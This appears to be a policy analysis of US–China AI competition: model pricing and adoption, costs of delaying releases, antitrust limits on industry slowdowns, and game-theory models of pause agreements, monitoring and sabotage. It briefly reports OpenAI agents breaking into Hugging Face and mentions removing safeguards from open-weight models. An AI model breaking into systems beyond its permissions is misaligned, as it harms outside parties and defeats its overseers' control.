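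Sol cost twice as much as Kimi K3 per token but only 8 percent more per task. These estimates leave out input costs, and the author had to infer most of the token counts from published totals. But *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports the same mismatch between token price and task cost for two American models. In that test, Opus 5 cost less per token than Sol but at least 21 percent more for the same work.

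The best Chinese model was therefore not much cheaper than its American rivals in August, but Chinese models were far cheaper for work that a weaker model can do, such as sorting customer messages. American companies have since cut their prices. Anthropic now charges $40 for a million output tokens from its most expensive models, down from $50 (Franzen, 2026). Chinese prices can also rise. A million output tokens from DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost about $0.87 in July (Fortune, 2026) but $3.96 around September, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026).

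Developers are using open models for a growing share of their work, but most of their spending still goes to American models, from customers who pay for quality. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled 13 percent of the text in April and more than half in August. Anthropic alone still received nearly two thirds of the spending, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

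Some companies have switched outright to Chinese models. In July, Fortune (2026) cited a report that the start-up Lindy had dropped Anthropic's models for DeepSeek's. Fortune also reported that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, halved its AI spending by moving staff to Kimi and GLM. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi and disclosed this only after the release.

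Between 16 and 24 percent of American AI start-ups use Chinese open models, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*. The article also repeats the common but incorrect claim that 80 percent of American AI start-ups use Chinese models. The 80 percent refers only to start-ups that use open models.

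### The House investigation

After a seven-month investigation into why American companies choose these models, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in November that the models are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also concluded that no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that companies can also run the models on their own servers, so they don't have to send sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

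Airbnb told investigators that it runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen in the United States. These models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers anything, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). According to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*, Airbnb has separately described its use of Chinese models as "limited" and said it relies mainly on American ones.

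When a company like Airbnb chooses Qwen over Claude, Anthropic loses a sale and Alibaba earns nothing directly. Part of the money the company would have spent on Claude goes to whoever runs the servers, often an American cloud company. American cloud companies also sell access to Chinese models. Microsoft has offered DeepSeek's R1, and in October Amazon added Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Bedrock, its service for renting models. Zhipu told Global Times that Amazon pays it a share of the revenue. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to it.

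The chairs fear that Chinese developers will raise prices once American companies depend on them. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Their report compares this risk with what happened with Huawei's telephone equipment. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace it. The comparison is imperfect, because a company that has downloaded a model can usually keep using it under the old license, although it may have to pay for the next version.

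*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes 12 recommendations, which include creating an American open-weight program and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The government has already told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. A wider ban would help American developers and hurt many of their customers. DoorDash, for example, pays no developer for the Chinese models it now uses and would have to replace them.

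### An illustrative six-month delay

The cost of delaying a model depends mostly on which other developers have to delay theirs too. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), so an imaginary closed-model developer of about the same size would expect to sell about $34 billion over six months. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old, so if the imaginary developer released nothing new for six months, about $27 billion of its sales would be at risk.

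Most of that money would still come in, because customers would keep using the older models. The split below is an assumption, in billions of dollars:

| Where the $27 billion goes | This developer waits alone | All American developers wait | Chinese developers wait too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's older models | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| American rivals | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese models | 1 | 2 | 1 |
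| Postponed until the release | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody, because customers drop the project | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the developer waits alone, it permanently loses $7 billion, about a fifth of its expected revenue. Most of this goes to American companies with newer models. Customers can switch quickly because few are tied to subscriptions. In the first half of 2026, 83 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from usage charges, according to The Irish Times. If all American developers wait, the loss falls to $3 billion. If Chinese developers also wait, it falls by only another $1 billion.

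These results depend on how much work would go to Chinese models. The table assumes that little would, because customers who want the newest model care about quality, and the best Chinese models are several months behind. According to ChinaTalk, American developers' lost revenue would also not necessarily go to Chinese ones. But if Chinese models took $6 billion in the second case instead of $2 billion, a delay by all American developers would cost this developer as much as delaying alone.

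The developer might also have to cut its prices to keep customers, because Chinese models could be close to its older ones by the end of the six months. If it cut prices by 20 percent, as Anthropic did for its Opus models in September, and did so for the last three months, it would lose almost $3 billion, more than it would lose directly to Chinese models. Lower prices would increase use, which would recover some of this loss.

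Sales postponed by a delayed release aren't fully recoverable. A company that waits until September for a better coding model doesn't go back and buy the work the model would have done in March. The developer makes up the loss only if the new model stays the best for as long as it would have without the delay. That is likely if rivals delay too, but a developer that delays alone might release its model just as a rival launches a better one.

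Costs would barely fall in the meantime. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, and it must pay for many contracts whether or not it uses the capacity (Muppidi and Hirsch, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*). It had about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, so it could survive the losses in the table, but a smaller developer might run out of money.

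The one real case was too brief to show much. Buntz reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, took it offline three days later under export controls and brought it back on July 1. Anthropic's revenue that quarter still rose to $11.56 billion, from about $4.7 billion the quarter before, but Fable had been on sale for only three days before it was withdrawn, so few customers had come to depend on it.

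### Rules that apply to only some developers

American rules already treat the two countries' models differently, because the Trump administration's unpublished testing framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. Trump ordered the framework on June 2. It is nominally voluntary, but the Center for American Progress describes it as a secret licensing system in practice. Officials reportedly considered acting against the Chinese models, but American technology companies objected.

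The exemption benefits companies that use Chinese models and the cloud providers that sell access to them. But it also means officials can delay an American developer's model while a Chinese competitor releases one with similar abilities, which American customers can download the same day. The American developer then loses some sales to the Chinese model, and the delay doesn't prevent the danger that officials were worried about.

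Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Five months later, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Anyone can download that model and, for a few thousand dollars of computing, remove its safeguards. Withholding Mythos may still have been worthwhile, because it gave defenders five months to fix their software. But Anthropic lost sales by holding its model back, and Zhipu did not have to do the same.

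Washington cannot close this gap alone. It could forbid American companies to use a Chinese model, but it would need Beijing to stop the developer from publishing the weights. An agreement that made Chinese developers test their models before publication would remove a disadvantage American developers now have. But American developers could end up worse off if both governments signed the same rule and Beijing enforced it loosely. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its public share sale that its safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than those of less restricted competitors.

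State laws may widen the difference. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of frontier models. An American company with offices and customers in the state can't easily avoid this requirement, but it is harder to enforce against a Chinese developer that only posts its model weights online.

### What developers could save

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with contracts that run as late as 2045. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because it had bought $5 billion of capacity on short contracts, which cost much more than long ones. Developers rush to buy capacity partly because their competitors do, and none has stayed ahead for long.

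If all the companies stopped racing at the same time, each could spend less on training without losing customers to the others, and could use the freed chips to serve customers. The savings would come slowly because some contracts last for years. Anthropic can cancel a contract with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, but its $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036.

Investors may not welcome the saving, because they invested for growth. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus ties the company's success to continuing to develop the most advanced models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's central plan as using AI to build better AI. A joint limit on automated research would block that plan.

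A long cap might also push American companies out of the cheaper part of the market. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a financial squeeze that drives them toward wealthy customers and government contracts, leaving price-sensitive countries to China. The forecast rested partly on an apparent slowdown in model improvement. Progress in 2026 proved that wrong, but a fixed cap would deliberately create the same conditions.

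Developers could gain more from avoiding accidents than from spending less. OpenAI halted training and faced state investigations after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September Altman postponed the company's initial public offering, which had been expected in 2026. Anthropic also delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A disaster at one company could lead governments to restrict all of them, so even the most careful developer has an interest in minimum standards for the others, including Chinese developers, whose models run inside American companies.

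### Whether the leaders want to shut others out

Many people suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want safety rules to keep competitors out. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's essay was a case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. China Daily called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

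Some safety rules would put start-ups and open-weight developers at a disadvantage. Scott Alexander estimated that safety testing would cost $25 million, which is about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter but could be half the budget of a start-up that has raised $50 million. Open-weight developers can't guard their weights or monitor their customers, so requiring them to do so would come close to banning powerful open-weight models. Companies that sell closed models would profit from such rules, whatever their reasons for supporting them.

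A limit on speed has the opposite effect, because it restricts the leading companies first. In September, according to Roytburg, the analyst Dan Ives argued that Meta and other developers could catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. A company that wanted only to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for such a limit, unless it expected the limit to stop challengers just before they caught up. The effect of a rule also depends on its thresholds. California's SB 53 has one for computing and another of $500 million for revenue, which Lohn thinks spare companies that couldn't afford the burden.

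The companies' conduct gives mixed evidence about their motives. Anthropic has made some sacrifices alone, such as delaying training, but Mowshowitz concludes from its prospectus that it will slow down substantially only if the whole industry does. One would expect this equally from a company trying to entrench itself and from a sincere company that didn't want to lose customers to less careful rivals. Suspicion about the companies' motives is therefore a good reason to check whom each rule would exclude, but not to reject all the rules.

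### Antitrust law

Competitors can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. On September 18 four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers. They say the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this made subscriptions worth less. As evidence they cite a July statement signed by senior employees of several companies, and the public support that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave Amodei's September essay on the day he published it. (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*)

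The subscribers object to a private agreement among companies to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This distinction broadly follows American law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and someone who proves harm can collect three times the damages.

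A good motive may not help the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would make buildings less safe. The subscribers' case is weaker on whether the companies agreed to slow down at all. Publicly praising an essay isn't a contract to do so, and Luria said in September that the companies weren't "actually slowing down" because none had announced a moratorium on training.

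Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. A company can publish its own safety measures without a waiver, but companies that agree not to train a larger model before a set date would be taking a serious legal risk without one.

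The danger of an antitrust waiver is that competitors who meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices or customers. A narrow waiver would have to specify the permitted topics, and an official could sit in on the meetings, though Amodei thought the government would not need to take part.

An agreement with China could remove most of the antitrust risk if Washington turned it into binding rules, because companies that obey a federal rule are not conspiring with each other. A diplomatic understanding that left the details to the companies would not give them the same protection. The Americans' suggestion that AI companies in both countries police themselves could therefore carry antitrust risk if the companies agreed on limits in addition to sharing warnings.

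### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

People who want an AI treaty sometimes point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement that limited ozone-damaging chemicals called CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. The American company DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, fought regulation for years. In 1986 it came out in favor of international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

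New scientific evidence mattered, but so did the business case. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and the company had a good chance of leading the market for substitutes. The substitutes cost more, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. A US-only rule would have let foreign producers keep selling the cheaper CFCs. An international limit created a market for the substitutes, and the treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Developing countries had ten more years to comply and later received money to help them switch.

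An industry can gain from a treaty if its leading companies can sell a substitute for the restricted product and the treaty also binds their competitors. An AI agreement could meet the second condition by covering Chinese open-weight models. This would help American developers for much the same reason that limits on foreign CFCs helped DuPont, especially if countries outside the agreement couldn't sell unrestricted models to its members.

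The comparison mostly fails on the first condition. Anthropic gets substantially all its revenue from AI, so it can't give up its main product as DuPont could. A cap on capabilities also doesn't create demand for a substitute, because a capped developer's customers keep using today's models, which Chinese companies also sell. A rule that required better security and monitoring without capping capabilities would come closer, because American companies could sell the required security and monitoring. The security companies whose shares rose in September are in some ways better placed than the developers to do what DuPont did.

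CFCs were also easier to restrict than AI models. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and each smuggled canister held a limited amount. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can copy them without limit, so a single developer outside the agreement could supply the whole world. American developers would then bear the agreement's costs with little of the protection that made supporting the CFC treaty profitable for DuPont.

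## When each government would keep an agreement and when it would break it

A joint pause would preserve the American lead, but either government could do better by secretly continuing development while the other kept its word. That temptation could destroy an agreement that both governments want. Gan, whose catch-up formula shows how long a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped, also uses game theory to work out when both governments would keep the agreement. This involves assigning each side a payoff for every combination of choices, then working out what each would choose.

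### The prisoner's dilemma

In Gan's game, each country either pauses or advances. Survival is worth 1 unit to a country, and control over the strategic benefits of advanced AI is worth another 4. If both countries make the same choice, each can expect half of that control. A catastrophe would destroy all of this value for both. Its probability is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

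| Outcome for one country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe × value, minus cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret while the rival pauses (breakout) | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 2.5 by pausing too and 3.2 by advancing. If China advances, the United States gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. The United States gets more by advancing in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although they would have gotten 2.5 each if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause does not solve it, because a country gains the most from breaking its promise when it expects its rival to keep theirs.

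### Enough monitoring, at a price both will pay

Monitoring can change this calculation if a government that discovers a breakout still has time to respond before it loses its position. That time is the response window. In Gan's game, a country that discovers a breakout within the window resumes its own development, and both countries then race. The cheater's payoff is 1.0 if the other country catches it in time and 3.2 otherwise.

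Let q be the chance of catching a breakout in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q ≤ 2.5,

which means q must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Gan assumes that discoveries come at random, at an average rate of m per month, so over a window of w months q = 1 − e^(−mw). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives the first condition for cooperation:

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w ≈ 0.383 / w.

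Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. A joint pause gives each country 1.5 more than a race, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower costs. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m for each country. If that exceeds 1.5, both countries would rather race than pay it, so the second condition is

m ≤ 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.0556.

At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, and the monitoring rate must be between 0.0319 and 0.0556 discoveries per month. Monitoring at the lowest rate in that range reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still above the 1.0 from racing.

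At this minimum rate, which is much lower than one might expect, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout, and 68 percent of attempts would succeed. The governments in Gan's model still don't cheat, because being caught in time is bad enough to make the gamble a poor one. A real government might want better protection, but even if both countries paid the full 1.5, the chance of catching a breakout in time would be only about 49 percent. Officials who insisted on near-certain detection would need much cheaper methods or would have to value the agreement much more.

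The threat to resume development must also be believable. Once the United States had found China cheating, it would get 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so it would race. If a race were much more dangerous than Gan assumes, waiting could be the better choice, and China would then have no reason to fear discovery.

### The 19-month limit

Although the gap in capability stays the same during a joint pause, companies keep installing chips, so a secret program that begins later catches up sooner. The Chinese catch-up time sets the American response window. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the window shrinks and monitoring costs more:

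| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Cooperation becomes too expensive in month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556). Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but paying them would leave both countries worse off than racing.

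A treaty with a fixed standard for inspections could fail even sooner. If it required inspectors to discover any breakout within ten months, that would be soon enough at first, but a breakout begun in month 12 would succeed after 8.6 months. The governments could tighten the standard each year or agree at the start to end the pause earlier. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it is still unclear under what conditions such limits should be relaxed.

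The limit is a serious problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scheme, because it includes a five-year pause. But Plan A would also put the supply of new chips under joint control. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows, so a pause that also stopped the growth in chips would remove this limit, as long as neither country could build up a hidden stock of chips.

### What changes the date

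Gan recalculates the limit under other assumptions:

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 or later |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Resuming development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
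| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in an open race, not 50 | 10.8 |

If monitoring cost half as much, a response window of 3.45 months would be enough. Gan's example is a 36-month pause. After month 31.8, the pause would end before a new breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies, but this does not mean that cooperation collapses then.

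Shared safety research makes the pause safer. If the follower matched the leader's safety research, the simulated chance of catastrophe in a 36-month joint pause would fall by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6. Both countries would then pay more for monitoring and be less tempted to cheat. The benefit remains unless checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

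China's own research strength matters even more. IFP's compute estimate implies that Chinese research runs at about a quarter of the American speed, roughly twice what Gan assumes. In Gan's closest case, the follower's own research runs at 27 percent of the leader's speed, the window starts at 9.1 months, and cooperation lasts only eight months. If IFP is right about compute, eight months is a better estimate than 19.

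If China had as much compute as the United States but was still six months behind, the window would be only 4.4 months and deterrence would need 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could start at Gan's baseline cost. At half that cost, an agreement could start, but by the same equations it would last only about five months. If the two countries had equal capabilities, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once. Cooperation could then last 12 months if a cheater needed a year's lead to gain a decisive advantage, but it could not begin if six months were enough.

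### How much the dates can bear

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and the result depends heavily on them. In the simulation discussed earlier, where a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than answer a breakout, so its threat to resume becomes believable only after six months of safety research. With those risks and the usual monitoring cost, cooperation can begin in month 6.1 and lasts until month 10.4. When Gan lowers the leader's own risk at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately. So governments that disagree about the danger could also disagree about whether the agreement is worth keeping.

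The game also assumes that passing the other country's paused models is valuable in itself. If the United States ignored a Chinese breakout for the full 36 months, China would temporarily overtake it, but American developers would then resume and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The Chinese government would therefore gain little from this breakout if it cared only about building such AI first, but it could gain a great deal if it expected to use a temporary lead for cyberattacks or military pressure.

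Gan examines one round of decisions at a time. Governments that expected to renew an agreement repeatedly would have more to lose by cheating, which should make cooperation easier. False alarms would make it harder, but the game assumes there are none. The game also accounts for the money and staff needed for monitoring but not for the secrets that inspectors might learn, which could be the greater loss for both militaries.

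Even when both conditions hold, racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that if both countries race, neither can gain by stopping alone. A government that is sure the other will cheat does best by cheating too. Enough monitoring makes cooperation possible, but each government still has to expect the other to cooperate.

### If winning is too dangerous to want

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma. People justify such a race by saying that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both beliefs are true, a race would be disastrous even for the country in front.

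The risk of war is one reason to keep an agreement. An American AI system able to defeat China's nuclear deterrent would threaten the Chinese state's survival, so Beijing might attack American data centers before the system was finished. Keeping the research secret would not easily solve this, because China could keep pace if its spies stole the research and would have more reason to use force if they couldn't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on this work, adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

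Losing control of the system is another danger. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability, since rivals could match gradual progress. A sudden leap would give researchers the least time to learn how to control the system. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give a few people overwhelming power at home, which Katzke and Futerman think could end American democracy. That danger may not restrain a government much, because the officials deciding whether to race might be the ones who gained the power.

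With these dangers included, each country prefers a joint pause to a successful breakout. Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for a joint pause, 2 for advancing alone, 1 for a race and 0 for pausing alone. (Their table prints the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which contradicts their text.) A country that believes its rival will pause with probability p should pause if

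10p ≥ 2p + 1(1 − p),

which is true whenever p is at least one ninth. A government would need to be only 11 percent confident in its rival. Inspections could be far from perfect, and the agreement would hardly need punishments.

With Gan's other numbers unchanged, this account applies only if a country advancing alone faces more than a 34 percent chance of catastrophe, the point above which breaking out is worse for it than a joint pause. Gan assumes 20 percent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much risk officials believe they would run by winning. An official who thinks American developers can control what they build will still see a prisoner's dilemma.

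Trust can also fail when both governments see the danger. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American officials think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of disaster. They also see a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't, and they consider Chinese dominance just as bad, so they go ahead. If new evidence lowered their 20 percent estimate to 5 percent, they would decide not to build it, even though their goals were the same.

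The argument applies to projects to build superintelligence, a smaller set than many pacing proposals cover. Katzke and Futerman think that controls on AI in general are unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military uses are too hard to tell apart and inspections would reveal too much. They are more hopeful about controls on superintelligence because a project to build it would need enormous data centers of its own. In 2026, however, the companies that want to build it also sell models to hundreds of millions of people and train new ones on much the same kinds of chips. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less compute.

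Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show how the situation can shift from one kind of game to another. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their model compares the harm from an uncontrolled system with the benefit of winning safely, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result also depends on the gap between the countries, on how much the winner gains over the loser, and on how sure they are that superintelligence is possible:

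| Stable result | When it occurs |
|---|---|
| Both pause | Both governments think losing control would be far worse than losing the race |
| Both race | Each fears the rival's victory more than catastrophe, especially when they are almost level |
| Both pause or both race | Both prefer a joint pause but fear pausing alone |
| The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader expects to win anyway, while the follower sees a chance to overtake |

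American critics of a slowdown fear the last case, which is a real possibility when China is several months behind. Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a joint pause are rare now, but argue that growing concern about AI is making them more common. They cite polls in which 64 percent of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Those polls are only indirect evidence of what governments would do, and Trump still rejected a slowdown in September.

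### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, described a way for rivals to restrain each other without trust. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into permanent dominance. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project before that happened, and both countries would then hold back.

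*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks of increasing severity, from hacking and corrupting a model to destroying data centers or chip factories. It cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program as a precedent. The standoff is stable only if each country can see what the other is doing and can disrupt it.

In Gan's game, a cheater that is caught still gets a payoff of 1.0 from the race that follows. If sabotage left it with nothing and did not start a war, a 22 percent chance of being caught would be enough to deter it, instead of 32 percent. The same amount of monitoring would then support cooperation until about month 30. Under these assumptions, the threat of sabotage could strengthen an agreement, but it would not replace monitoring, because a government can't sabotage a project it hasn't found.

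Critics doubt that the threat would work so reliably. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the strict treaty described earlier, argues in *Refining MAIM* that nobody has defined a red line for AI development that governments could monitor, and that threats to attack may not be believable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard it is to see a rival's progress. Unlike a nuclear missile launch, an important advance in training methods may leave no trace outside the company that made it. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a country might not know who attacked it or be able to retaliate effectively.

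The threat could also become more dangerous with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that fear of sabotage could slow both countries and prevent a race. But if developers learned to protect their systems against hackers and saboteurs, missile strikes would be the only threat left. American companies need better security to stop China from stealing their models. That security would help them keep their lead, but it could also remove the milder ways of enforcing a pause.

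### What rivals learn about each other

An agreement would also tell each government more about the other's progress, and this can either calm a race or intensify it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two countries that divide their effort between speed and safety. A country's performance k is its capability minus its effort on safety, and its chance of winning is

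P = e^(dk₁) / (e^(dk₁) + e^(dk₂)).

The variable d measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small performance lead raises a country's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a country wins 55 percent of the time if d is 2 and 88 percent if d is 20. If the winner neglected safety, its technology may cause a disaster that hurts both countries equally.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to bring victory. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity (how much a country loses when its rival wins), up to a maximum of 1. The follower chooses an even lower level. If enmity is 0.9, a leader with a gap of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.33, which means a two-in-three chance of disaster if it wins. With a gap of 0.1, the chance is almost nine in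 ten.

If rival countries learn that one is far ahead, the follower may give up and the leader can be careful, but if they learn that they are close, both cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive, and they illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages". American officials believed they were far behind and built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Honest disclosure might have prevented that buildup. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the Americans hurried to catch up.

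The race to build an atomic bomb became more decisive as scientists learned more. Around 1940, their estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the Americans and British had a much better idea of how to build a bomb. They spent far more to build one quickly, and later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller, who worked for them, had feared it might ignite the atmosphere.

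AI is probably now more like the bomb project in 1942 than in 1940. When Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote, many experts still thought human-level AI was decades away, but developers today can predict much better what a larger training run will achieve. If so, exchanging exact capability scores could be risky when the two countries are nearly level. Exchanging safety methods or incident reports would reveal less about who is ahead. The same problem could arise when a pause ended, because each government would have learned from inspections how close the other was.

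How a follower reacts also depends on how hostile it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a weak or only moderately hostile follower will not use a risky technology unless it catches up, while a strong and very hostile one may use it while still behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency. A follower that thinks it is losing can therefore be more dangerous than one that believes it still has time. This is a reason not to tell Beijing that it has already lost.

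A leader could also reward a follower for not racing. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Countries without nuclear weapons made a similar bargain when they gave up the bomb in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. When winning is very valuable, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower. For AI, the United States would also have to choose discoveries that didn't help China catch up, or sharing them would shorten its own response window.

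### Companies that compete inside each country

Gan treats each country as a single player, but several companies in each are racing one another. Bharath Reddy's commentary in The Indian Express, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, describes a collective action problem at two levels. A company that slows down loses ground to other companies, and a country that restrains all its companies loses ground to other countries. Reddy expects the governments to settle for warnings about incidents, common test methods and checks on who can use dangerous models.

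*Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies companies whose work creates a shared risk of disaster. It finds that when this risk is high compared with profits, a company wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If companies can't quickly tell whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each waits for the others to give up. A government can end this contest among companies at home by ordering them all to stop at once, but it can't order foreign companies to stop.

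Gan's simulations suggest that a foreign rival makes catastrophe much more likely. If American companies could coordinate and no other country were developing AI, they would devote 0.06 percent of their compute to making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. With China racing, American companies that followed this policy would lose their lead in about 14 months. The best constant share that keeps the lead is 2.5 percent, and the global chance of catastrophe is then 57 percent. Most of that risk comes from China's developers, so the American government would still face much of the danger even if it got its own companies to coordinate.

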